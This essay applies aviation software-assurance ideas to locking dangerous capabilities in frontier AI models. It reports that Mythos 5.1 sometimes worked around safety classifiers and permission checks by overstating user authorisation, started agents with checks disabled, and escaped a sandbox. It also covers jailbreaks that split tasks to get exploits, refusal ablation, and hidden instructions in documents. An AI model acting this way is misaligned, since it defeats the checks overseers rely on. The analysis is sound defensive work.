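- Benign uses, such as debugging. The classifiers should allow these, apart from some mistakes.

Anthropic deliberately makes the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". When the model launched in June, the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The biology classifier initially covered nearly all of biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier in August, which reduced its interruptions by about 85%.

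The cybersecurity lock failed in a well-publicised case. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on the model three days after its launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could do the same things, so the technique had not unlocked any of the model's unusual abilities. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

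The repair took less than three weeks, which is much quicker than retraining the main model. But each repair also changes the lock, so an avionics developer would have to work out which earlier tests were still valid.

Outside testers later spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and could not get a working exploit from it alone. But in ten cases they split a task into smaller requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw and writing a test for the fix. In four of these cases they got an exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would have allowed each request, so the gap is in what the lock is specified to block.

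### Tools and permissions

A language model produces only text. When an agent searches a website or changes a file, an ordinary program has read the model's output and carried out the action. The supplier writes that program, so it can decide which actions are possible:

```
if tool = "search_manual" then
   search_manual(query);
else
   reject_request;
end if;
```

With this program around it, the assistant can only search the manual. It might still write an exploit, but it could not run the exploit or send it to another computer. The supplier could go further and display a reply only if every sentence in it appears in the manual.

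An avionics engineer would find a program that rejects requests for forbidden tools the most familiar of these locks. It has only a few lines, each of which can be traced to a requirement, and a tester can cover both outcomes of its decision to allow or reject a request. The tester can show that the program will reject a forbidden request without knowing why the model made it.

However, the lock is only as good as the software that enforces it, and agents sometimes look for ways round a restriction in order to finish a task. Deactivated avionics code, such as the nose-door check on a passenger aircraft, does not do this. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission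 checks turned off. Anthropic had also seen an earlier model, Opus 5, occasionally try to get round classifiers or network restrictions.

These events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, and the models seemed to be trying to do what the user had asked. But an agent that produces a million completions could have up to 100 such events. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but it matters here because the supplier wants to lock the model's ability to find software flaws, and that ability is also useful for escaping the lock.

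The supplier can reduce this risk by offering fewer tools. It is hard to escape through a program that accepts only a search phrase, and much easier through one that runs any command the model writes.

### Access tiers and the configuration pin

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's launch post of 9 November, describes Fable and Mythos as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which allow Anthropic to offer it to all users. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through two verification programmes.

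Anthropic's system card for the previous version, 5.1, states that the two products have identical weights. The company can also remove the safeguards separately. When it launched version 5, it planned to give some biologists a model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

This arrangement resembles the cargo-door software, where a pin in the connector switches on the nose-door check for freighters. In both cases, a developer maintains one product for different customers and has chosen which of them get the extra function, so exploit-writing in Fable looks more like deactivated code than like something Anthropic forgot to remove.

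When the pin is set for a passenger aircraft, the program never reaches the nose-door check, whatever the speed or thrust. Fable's weights, by contrast, still process a request for an exploit, and a classifier has to recognise it, so someone can reword the request and try again to get past the classifier.

A mechanic can also physically check a pin's setting, whereas an access tier depends on who the user is and what they intend to do. Somebody can steal an approved user's password, and an approved employee can change jobs or misuse the model. Identity can also be hard to establish. The June export controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, but the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

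Fable's lock can also change which model answers. On most interfaces, one of Anthropic's weaker models answers flagged requests to Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user did not type can trigger the switch. A manual page about toxic solvents might therefore send a routine question about cleaning a panel to the weaker model. If the supplier built the assistant on Fable and left this feature on, it would have to test both models against M-12 and M-13. If it turned the feature off, it would have to decide what the technician sees when the lock triggers by mistake.

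### The avionics duties

An avionics reviewer would first ask whether anybody intended and specified the locked function. Anthropic intended its model to be good at cybersecurity, and Mythos is the product for people who need that ability. The maintenance supplier has no requirement for it. The supplier could write a derived requirement that the assistant shall never output an exploit, but this would specify the lock without giving the locked ability a purpose. The ability would still be closer to extraneous code than to deactivated code. An unnoticed ability is worse, because no one has written a rule against using it.

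Locks also vary in how exactly they are specified. A list of permitted tools is exact. The rules for access tiers can be fairly exact, at least about who is eligible. Anthropic's four categories are detailed, but a classifier has to learn from examples where "debugging" ends and "developing exploits" begins. Refusal training is the least exact, because the model also has to infer the user's purpose from the conversation.

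The reviewer would then look at how the supplier developed the barrier. A deactivation mechanism is part of the airborne software, so at level C it needs its own requirements, traces and tests. The supplier can provide these for a program that restricts tools or checks an account. A classifier has a narrower job than the main model and is easier to test, but it is also a neural network, and nobody can trace its weights to requirements. Refusal training has no separate mechanism to review.

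An analysis of inadvertent activation identifies the faults or ordinary events that could start the locked function. Most of the published tests instead check whether a determined attacker can start it. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal while researching medical spending, and none of the bounty attackers were looking for that kind of accident. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use comes closer, but it counts only the events it caught. The reviewer would also want to know what happens if the classifier crashes or responds too slowly, including whether the model's reply still goes out. For a program that restricts tools, an engineer can find out what happens when it fails by reading the code and disconnecting components in a test.

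The locked part also needs verification. Just as a manufacturer tests the nose-door check in the freighter configuration, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off, and the model produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench and in 245 of 250 trials on Firefox browser flaws. These results are useful for a safety assessment because they show how much damage a failed lock could do. Verification in the avionics sense would also have to show that the model writes only the exploit somebody asked for and stays within the system it was told to attack, which these tests did not show.

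### Locks inside and outside the weights

Refusal training is weaker evidence than an outside lock mainly because the refusals depend on the same weights as the ability they are supposed to lock. If the supplier trains the model on new workshop abbreviations, the same update may weaken the refusals. An unusual prompt can also both trigger the ability and cause the model to misjudge whether it should use it. Similarly, Ariane 5's backup computer didn't help because it ran the same software as the main one.

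A refusal can also depend on a small part of the model. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that in each one, a single pattern of activations largely controlled whether it refused. When they removed the pattern, the models answered most of the harmful requests, and their other abilities barely changed. Such a refusal makes a poor lock, because one small change can disable it and leave the dangerous ability intact.

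An outside classifier has its own weights, so the supplier can test it separately, replace it without changing the main model, and keep it unchanged when updating the main model. A tool restriction is better still, because it limits what the system can do even if both the classifier and the main model are wrong. Aviation's run-time monitors work on the same principle.

But a lock outside the weights is not necessarily independent. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers scored real jailbreak attempts. The probe, which reads the main model's activations, agreed less with an outside classifier than two outside classifiers did with each other. That helps explain why the probe and a classifier worked so well together. The probe is only partly separate from the main model. It has its own weights and cannot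 change the main model's, but a developer would presumably have to retrain it whenever the main model changed.

#### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights removes most outside locks. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the weights in their own program, without a classifier, account check or tool restriction. Only the locks inside the weights remain, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Filtering the training data therefore matters more for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro than for one that a company keeps on its own servers.

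By contrast, if the maintenance supplier puts an open-weight model into a tablet, it controls the surrounding program, and a technician cannot easily replace that program. The supplier can add its own classifier and tool restrictions. It can also keep the weights fixed for years, which a company that rents access to a model may not be able to do. These locks could stop the assistant from accidentally damaging the airline's network, but they would not stop a criminal who wants an exploit, since the criminal can download the same model.

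### Combining several locks

No single lock has to be perfect if enough of them stand between a capability and any harm. Suppose that refusal training fails on 5% of harmful requests, a classifier misses 1%, and a tool restriction fails once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000005

of cases, or one in two million.

This is a serious argument, and Anthropic makes a version of it. The company thinks preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It keeps records of all traffic for 30 days partly for this purpose. System safety engineers also accept small risks, so requiring the locks never to fail would be stricter than the aviation standard for a whole aircraft.

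The calculation depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. If prompts that defeat the refusal training also get past the classifier half the time, the result is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.001, or one in 40,000, which is 50 times worse. An attacker will look for those prompts. The rates also assume a steady supply of similar requests, but someone who finds a working technique can reuse it until the developer notices. The rate of about five vulnerabilities per million attempts in Anthropic's last test therefore measures how hard a technique was to find, not the chance that a particular request will succeed.

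DO-178C also treats software failure rates with caution, and does not convert an assurance level into a probability of failure. A supplier that measured low failure rates for its locks could propose them as an alternative way to meet an objective, but it would have to persuade the regulator that the rates hold in the hangar as well as in testing.

Locking a capability seems achievable for the maintenance assistant, at least for some dangers. Few technicians will spend 30 hours looking for a jailbreak. If the surrounding program can only search approved manuals and display text from them, an exploit written by the model cannot run or reach the screen, even if the classifier misses it. The program would not block the torque value for the wrong nut, however, because that value is also in the manual.

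## Accepting unneeded parts that do no harm

Even with good locks, the maintenance assistant would contain abilities that trace to no requirement, and a reviewer who applied DO-178C strictly could object to that alone. Some of the people who know the standard best have worked on an alternative that lets developers keep unneeded parts if they can show that those parts do no harm.

### The Overarching Properties

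In December 2015, the FAA invited specialists from industry and government to a workshop on reducing the objectives in existing standards to a much smaller set. The group eventually settled on three, which it named the Overarching Properties. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them roughly like this:

- Intent: the record of what the product should do is a correct and complete account of what its stakeholders need. The stakeholders include regulators and safety assessors.
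- Correctness: the product does what the record calls for, in all foreseeable normal and abnormal conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not call for "has no unacceptable impact". An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

The first two are familiar, but innocuity is more permissive than the trace rule. DO-178C requires a developer to remove the forgotten counter from the cargo-door software. Under innocuity, the developer could keep it after storing the count in a 64-bit integer, which would take about 15 billion years to overflow, and checking that the counter doesn't slow the program down.

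Holloway gives two main reasons why the group did not forbid unneeded parts. The first is that a manufacturer may want to reuse an existing component but need only some of its functions. The second concerns derived requirements, which come from design decisions instead of from a higher requirement. Developers should already send them to the safety assessors, and innocuity gives extra assurance that these requirements do not introduce a safety problem.

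The permission has a constraint: "The safety assessment must address all of the implementation." Without this constraint, Holloway warns, someone might study the unneeded part by itself and miss how it interacts with the rest. An assessor who looked only at what Ariane 5's alignment function calculated in flight might have called it harmless and missed that an error in it could shut down the whole processor.

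Some parts cannot be analysed directly, such as a commercial component whose maker keeps the design secret. Holloway allows assessors to account for these parts by identifying limits on them. This option is likely to matter a great deal for a frontier model.

#### Standing and objections

The Overarching Properties are not official guidance. Holloway stresses that they would supplement DO-178C, not replace it, and that a cautious applicant could even propose to show all three properties by following DO-178C. Reactions at the first public presentation, in Texas in 2016, ranged from angry to eager. Ten years later, the FAA and NASA are still considering whether to use the properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit.

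Nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are enough. Holloway has challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still should not fly, and by 2019 no one had done so. This is fairly weak evidence, because people had little experience using the properties. Holloway argues more convincingly that nobody has proved DO-178C sufficient in the abstract either. But DO-178C has a long safety record, which the new approach lacks.

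*From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025) rejects five misconceptions about the properties: that they introduce new principles, are too abstract to use, apply only to aviation, are suited to a checklist, and are another name for qualities such as robustness.

The point about checklists matters most in practice. Under DO-178C, the applicant and the regulator start from agreed objectives and negotiate how to meet them, whereas under the Overarching Properties the applicant also has to propose the objectives and argue that they are sufficient. This suits a technology that has no agreed objectives yet, but it is demanding for the regulator, who has to find the flaw in a well-written argument. The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but case studies exposed deficiencies in the criteria. The group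 then turned to explicit arguments, and in 2019 Holloway thought it was too soon to know whether that approach would work in practice.

To show that the properties are practical, Daw and Holloway list more than a dozen applications. Most are case studies, so they are better evidence that engineers can argue that a system has these properties than that regulators will accept the argument. In one case study, a neural network monitored the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The researchers could not fully establish intent or correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative, but they did establish innocuity. An applicant can therefore show that a component is harmless without showing that it works, but normally needs all three properties for approval.

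### Innocuity for a neural network

Innocuity is about "parts" of an implementation, a word that already caused problems for the strict argument about capabilities. GE researchers Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the FAA, and found a way around it.

Paul and colleagues designed a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft lined up with the runway's centre line after touchdown. Each of three cameras sends images to its own subsystem, where a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and that line. The flight management system combines the three pairs of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. They assumed the system was at level A, because a failure could be catastrophic.

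Engineers cannot always identify parts of a network and trace them to requirements, so the researchers argued from failures instead:

1. List every way in which the network component could contribute to an unacceptable impact, including a wrong answer to an ordinary image.
2. For each one, write a requirement that deals with it, either on the component or on the equipment that receives its output.
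3. If the list is complete and the requirements deal with everything on it, no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact, whether anybody needs that part or not.

A network may give a wrong output for a normal image that differs from its training images. Requirements on the network alone cannot prevent this, so Paul and colleagues required the flight management system to announce a failure when all three sets of numbers disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

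That check works only if the networks make different mistakes. The researchers studied an existing network trained on simulated images of morning, afternoon, night and overcast conditions. Its error score was 15.7 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other conditions. If all three subsystems used this network, darkness could degrade them all at once, and they might give the same wrong answer.

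The argument also depends on a complete list of failures. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove mathematically for systems in real-world environments, and they present their own list only as examples. But their network outputs just two numbers. Either number can be missing, late or wrong, however strange the network's internal workings, and an engineer can work out what the aircraft would do in each case. A component that outputs free text can go wrong in many more ways.

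### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance uses the surrounding equipment to deal with a network's mistakes. Engineers put separate monitors around a component they cannot fully verify, and the system switches to a safe alternative when a monitor detects trouble. Cofer demonstrated this in 2020 with an aircraft that steered itself along runways and taxiways.

A neural network used camera images to estimate where the centre line was. Three monitors made their own estimates by conventional methods:

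- The first used the speed and direction from GPS to calculate how far the aircraft had moved sideways. This was normally the preferred estimate.
- The second looked for the painted line with ordinary edge and pattern detection. It took over if GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and it could also correct the GPS position.
- The third calculated the aircraft's position from measured accelerations. It served as a fallback when neither of the others was available.

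A selector continually chose the monitor with the most confident estimate. Another program, the contingency manager, compared the aircraft's present and predicted positions with the safe area and gave one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that they were correct. A fourth monitor checked whether the images resembled the network's training data, which helped the system decide when to return to normal after an intervention.

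The slow command avoided many unnecessary stops, which matters because an aircraft stopped on a runway is a hazard. An aircraft that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but only about 6 metres from half that speed. Slowing down therefore gives the network a little more time to recover before the aircraft has to stop.

The engineers tested the arrangement with networks they had deliberately trained badly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

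Cofer accepts that the network "may still contain surprises" but argues that the architecture stops them from affecting safety, and counts this as having no unintended functionality. This differs from the DO-178C approach because the claim is about the whole system. The network could contain any number of surplus functions as long as none could steer the aircraft off the runway.

#### Monitors that are hard to verify

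Cofer also questioned whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. If a monitor is just as complicated, they have two hard verification problems instead of one. A misuse classifier that is itself a neural network has this weakness.

The taxiing system largely avoided the problem because calculating a position from GPS is much simpler than recognising a line in a picture, and the aircraft could nearly always stop. Collision avoidance is harder because an airborne aircraft cannot stop. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system in which a network and a backup planner each propose a route, and other software predicts where both aircraft will go and selects a route. The backup has to find a safe route by itself, so it takes more work to verify than a brake command.

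Some protection was needed. Cofer's colleagues used a mathematical verification tool to check a collision-avoidance network. They found that the network turned away correctly in one kind of dangerous encounter but did not turn away in another, where an aircraft approached at the minimum distance.

### What regulators accept for machine learning

Regulators have so far accepted much less than the Overarching Properties might eventually allow. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its guidance on learning assurance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. Developers must document where their data came from, test on independent data, and give numerical bounds on how well the model generalises.

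EASA planned to accept only models trained offline by supervised learning at first, and none at assurance levels A or B. It does not lower a network's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system. A supplier could use a monitor to reduce the remaining risk, but would still have to carry out learning assurance.

EASA is turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its latest concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by reward) and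 systems that may operate with no human present.

The planned international standard for machine learning, ARP6983 or ED-324, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the standard, gave a target of June 2026. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The standard's first issue is still limited to supervised learning and to functions that the safety assessment puts no higher than level C.

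A frontier model would fit this scope badly. Pretraining has no separate set of human-checked answers, because each stretch of text is the answer for the text before it. Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue.

EASA worried mainly that the draft might not be ready in time. The FAA thought the draft concentrated too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for measurable characteristics, such as how much the output changes after a small change to the input, and then show that the delivered system meets them.

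#### The cruise-altitude adviser

The clearest approval of a method so far is the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on the network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins began with a paper describing the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and process, and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the regulations and recorded this in an approved issue paper, which is how the FAA normally settles a new question for a particular project. The FAA did not relax the requirements for the network even though it was a small component in a larger product.

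This shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, but it is weak evidence about unneeded functions, because the adviser is at level D, where no objective concerns unintended functions, and its network is far simpler than a language model.

Cofer suggested starting with functions of low criticality or networks of low complexity. A simple network with a few numerical inputs might qualify even at level A, if the developer could rule out unintended behaviour by mathematical analysis or extremely dense testing. Cofer did not expect complex networks to meet that standard yet. A general-purpose language model would have to start with functions of low criticality.

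AIA, a trade association for the US aerospace industry, argues that regulators should evaluate AI by its role in the system rather than by the model itself, and hold it to the same safety requirements as other technology with the same risk. AIA's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the position is close to the reasoning behind innocuity.

### Innocuity for the maintenance assistant

The supplier could try the same approach with the maintenance assistant. Only a few parts of the Overarching Properties refer to aircraft, and Daw and Holloway think adapting them to other fields is not hard.

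However, the definition of a failure condition covers only effects on an aircraft and the people in it. A technician who used the tablet to write an exploit against a bank would not cause a failure condition under that definition, so the ability to write exploits could pass as innocuous. The supplier can easily reword the definition, but somebody still has to decide who else it should cover.

Suppose the assessors include harm to the airline's computers and to outsiders in their assessment. They do not know everything the model can do, so they start with the ways it can affect anything outside itself and limit each one.

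| What leaves the model | Possible harm | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A choice of paragraph | The technician uses a value for the wrong part | The tablet shows only whole paragraphs from the approved manual that belong to the open work order |
| A search phrase | A hostile phrase damages the manual server | The program sends the phrase as data, caps its length and uses a read-only account |
| Nothing, or a late reply | The technician guesses from memory | After ten seconds, the tablet opens the manual at the right chapter |
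| Demand for memory and processor time | Another program on the tablet fails | The operating system gives the model a fixed share |

The work-order check is a simple run-time monitor. Each work order and each paragraph of the manual has a task number, so a few lines of ordinary code can compare them. The code is far easier to verify than a model that interprets questions. It would catch a torque value from a different task but not a mix-up between two nuts in the same task.

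That mix-up is a question of correctness rather than innocuity, because the supplier needs the model to find torque values and it would be doing this badly. The supplier would need evidence that the assistant meets M-12. Even a perfect argument that the surplus abilities do no harm would not reduce this risk, which is probably the most serious one in the hangar.

The supplier could also rely on people to check the assistant's output. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposed a sensible test for AI tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool needs qualification, the formal process of showing that people can rely on it, unless somebody fully and independently verifies its output, in which case it may not. So the airline could have a second technician look up every torque value independently. This would protect the aircraft well but remove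 much of the reason for buying the assistant.

### Harmless models and harmless systems

AI researchers have developed similar arguments for frontier models, usually as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument. Developers can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. The first two are closest to innocuity.

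*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer describes how a model could cause serious harm, designs tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, and tests the model on them. If the model fails despite a thorough effort to bring out its abilities, the developer argues that it could not carry out the real attack.

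A model that cannot write exploits is unlikely to write one even after a technician finds a new prompt, a classifier crashes or somebody steals the weights. This makes inability a strong argument for safety, but developers can no longer make that argument about exploit-writing for the strongest models.

A containment argument is about the system around the model. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) consider a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive data. A red team, playing the attacker, builds a version of the model that tries to leak data in a realistic test environment. The developer uses the results to estimate how well the safeguards would prevent leaks in real use.

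The maintenance supplier could run a simpler, harsher test by disconnecting the model and letting a tester type anything in its place. If the tester cannot damage the server, display unapproved text or block other programs, the model should not be able to either, whatever it learned in training. This holds only if the tester is good enough to find any flaw the model would find, which is a demanding condition for a frontier model.

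Changes to the system also affect the two arguments differently. If the supplier replaces the model with a newer one, an inability argument needs new tests. A containment argument may still hold, provided the tests assumed that the model could output anything and the new model is no better than the testers at finding flaws in the containment. If the airline later lets the assistant write to its maintenance records, the containment argument no longer describes the system, but the inability argument is unaffected.

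The narrow model that only scores paragraphs falls between the two. Nobody can get an exploit out of it as delivered. But if the supplier built it by changing the last layer of a frontier model, someone with the weights could put a normal output layer back.

### What a run of harmless trials proves

The supplier will probably also test the complete system and count harmful outcomes. Suppose it runs n independent trials and sees none. If the true rate of harmful outcomes is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

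(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rate is therefore no higher than about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If 30,000 recorded questions produce no harmful answer, the upper bound is one in 10,000. If technicians ask 200,000 questions a year, a rate at that bound would mean about 20 harmful answers a year, though the true number could be zero.

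To get a bound of one in 100,000, the supplier would need 300,000 clean trials. For catastrophic failures of large aircraft systems, the usual target is about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flying. This is one reason aviation depends so heavily on evidence from design and development.

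A single harmful outcome raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. After fixing the fault, the supplier needs fresh questions to claim 3/n again, because it has adjusted the system to pass the old ones. If graders miss half of the harmful answers, the bound on the true rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

It is easy to count trials as independent when they are not. A supplier might ask each of 300 questions 100 times, which also makes 30,000 trials. The repeats show how much the model's random sampling affects its answers, but they provide little evidence about other questions. If the supplier picked the 300 questions at random and the model nearly always behaves the same way on repeats, the bound is closer to 3/300, or 1%.

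The calculation applies only to situations like those in the sample. Suppose one question in 50,000 brings up a parts bulletin with a hidden instruction for AI systems. A random sample of 30,000 questions has about a 55% chance (0.99998³⁰⁰⁰⁰) of containing no such bulletin. The bound is still valid for the average question because these bulletins are so rare. But if a parts supplier starts putting the instruction in every bulletin, the share of questions that bring one up may rise to one in 100, and the old test no longer gives a bound for the new mix of questions. An attacker can cause even more failures by choosing the harmful input every time.

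### Capabilities nobody has listed

A strong reply in defense of the strict rule is that an assessor must know what an unneeded part can do to show that it does no harm. Nobody can list everything a frontier model can do, so nobody can show that all of it is harmless. The requirement that the safety assessment address the whole implementation then counts against the model, because some of the model's abilities are unknown. On this view, innocuity is a reasonable rule for a reused component with a manual, but not for a product whose own developer keeps discovering new abilities in it.

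A developer cannot show in general that a model lacks dangerous abilities, because a developer can test only for dangers that somebody has imagined. Statistical testing does not solve this problem, because a rare ability may never appear in the sample.

The reply is less effective against containment, because the assessors list the model's possible outputs and do not need to know what is inside it. The version of the assistant that only scores paragraphs has 40,001 possible outputs. The assessors can consider the harm from showing the wrong paragraph without knowing whether the model made a simple error, followed a hidden instruction or used an undiscovered ability. Holloway allows this kind of limit for a component that assessors cannot analyse directly.

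The defence weakens as the assistant's range of outputs grows. If the assistant writes its own answers, the assessors cannot consider every possible answer. Some might persuade a tired technician to skip an inspection, and no simple monitor can recognise all of those. An assistant that can also run programs or send messages has more ways to cause harm. For these versions, the assessors would again need to know a good deal about what the model can do and tends to do, so the strict reply applies almost fully.

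Containment also requires a complete list of the routes by which the model can affect anything else. The assessors might forget, for example, that the tablet saves every search phrase to a log, which another program later reads. This kind of list is at least familiar, because the routes run through ordinary software with defined interfaces, which engineers can trace and test under DO-178C. They can still miss something, as the flaw in Mythos 5.1's sandbox showed.
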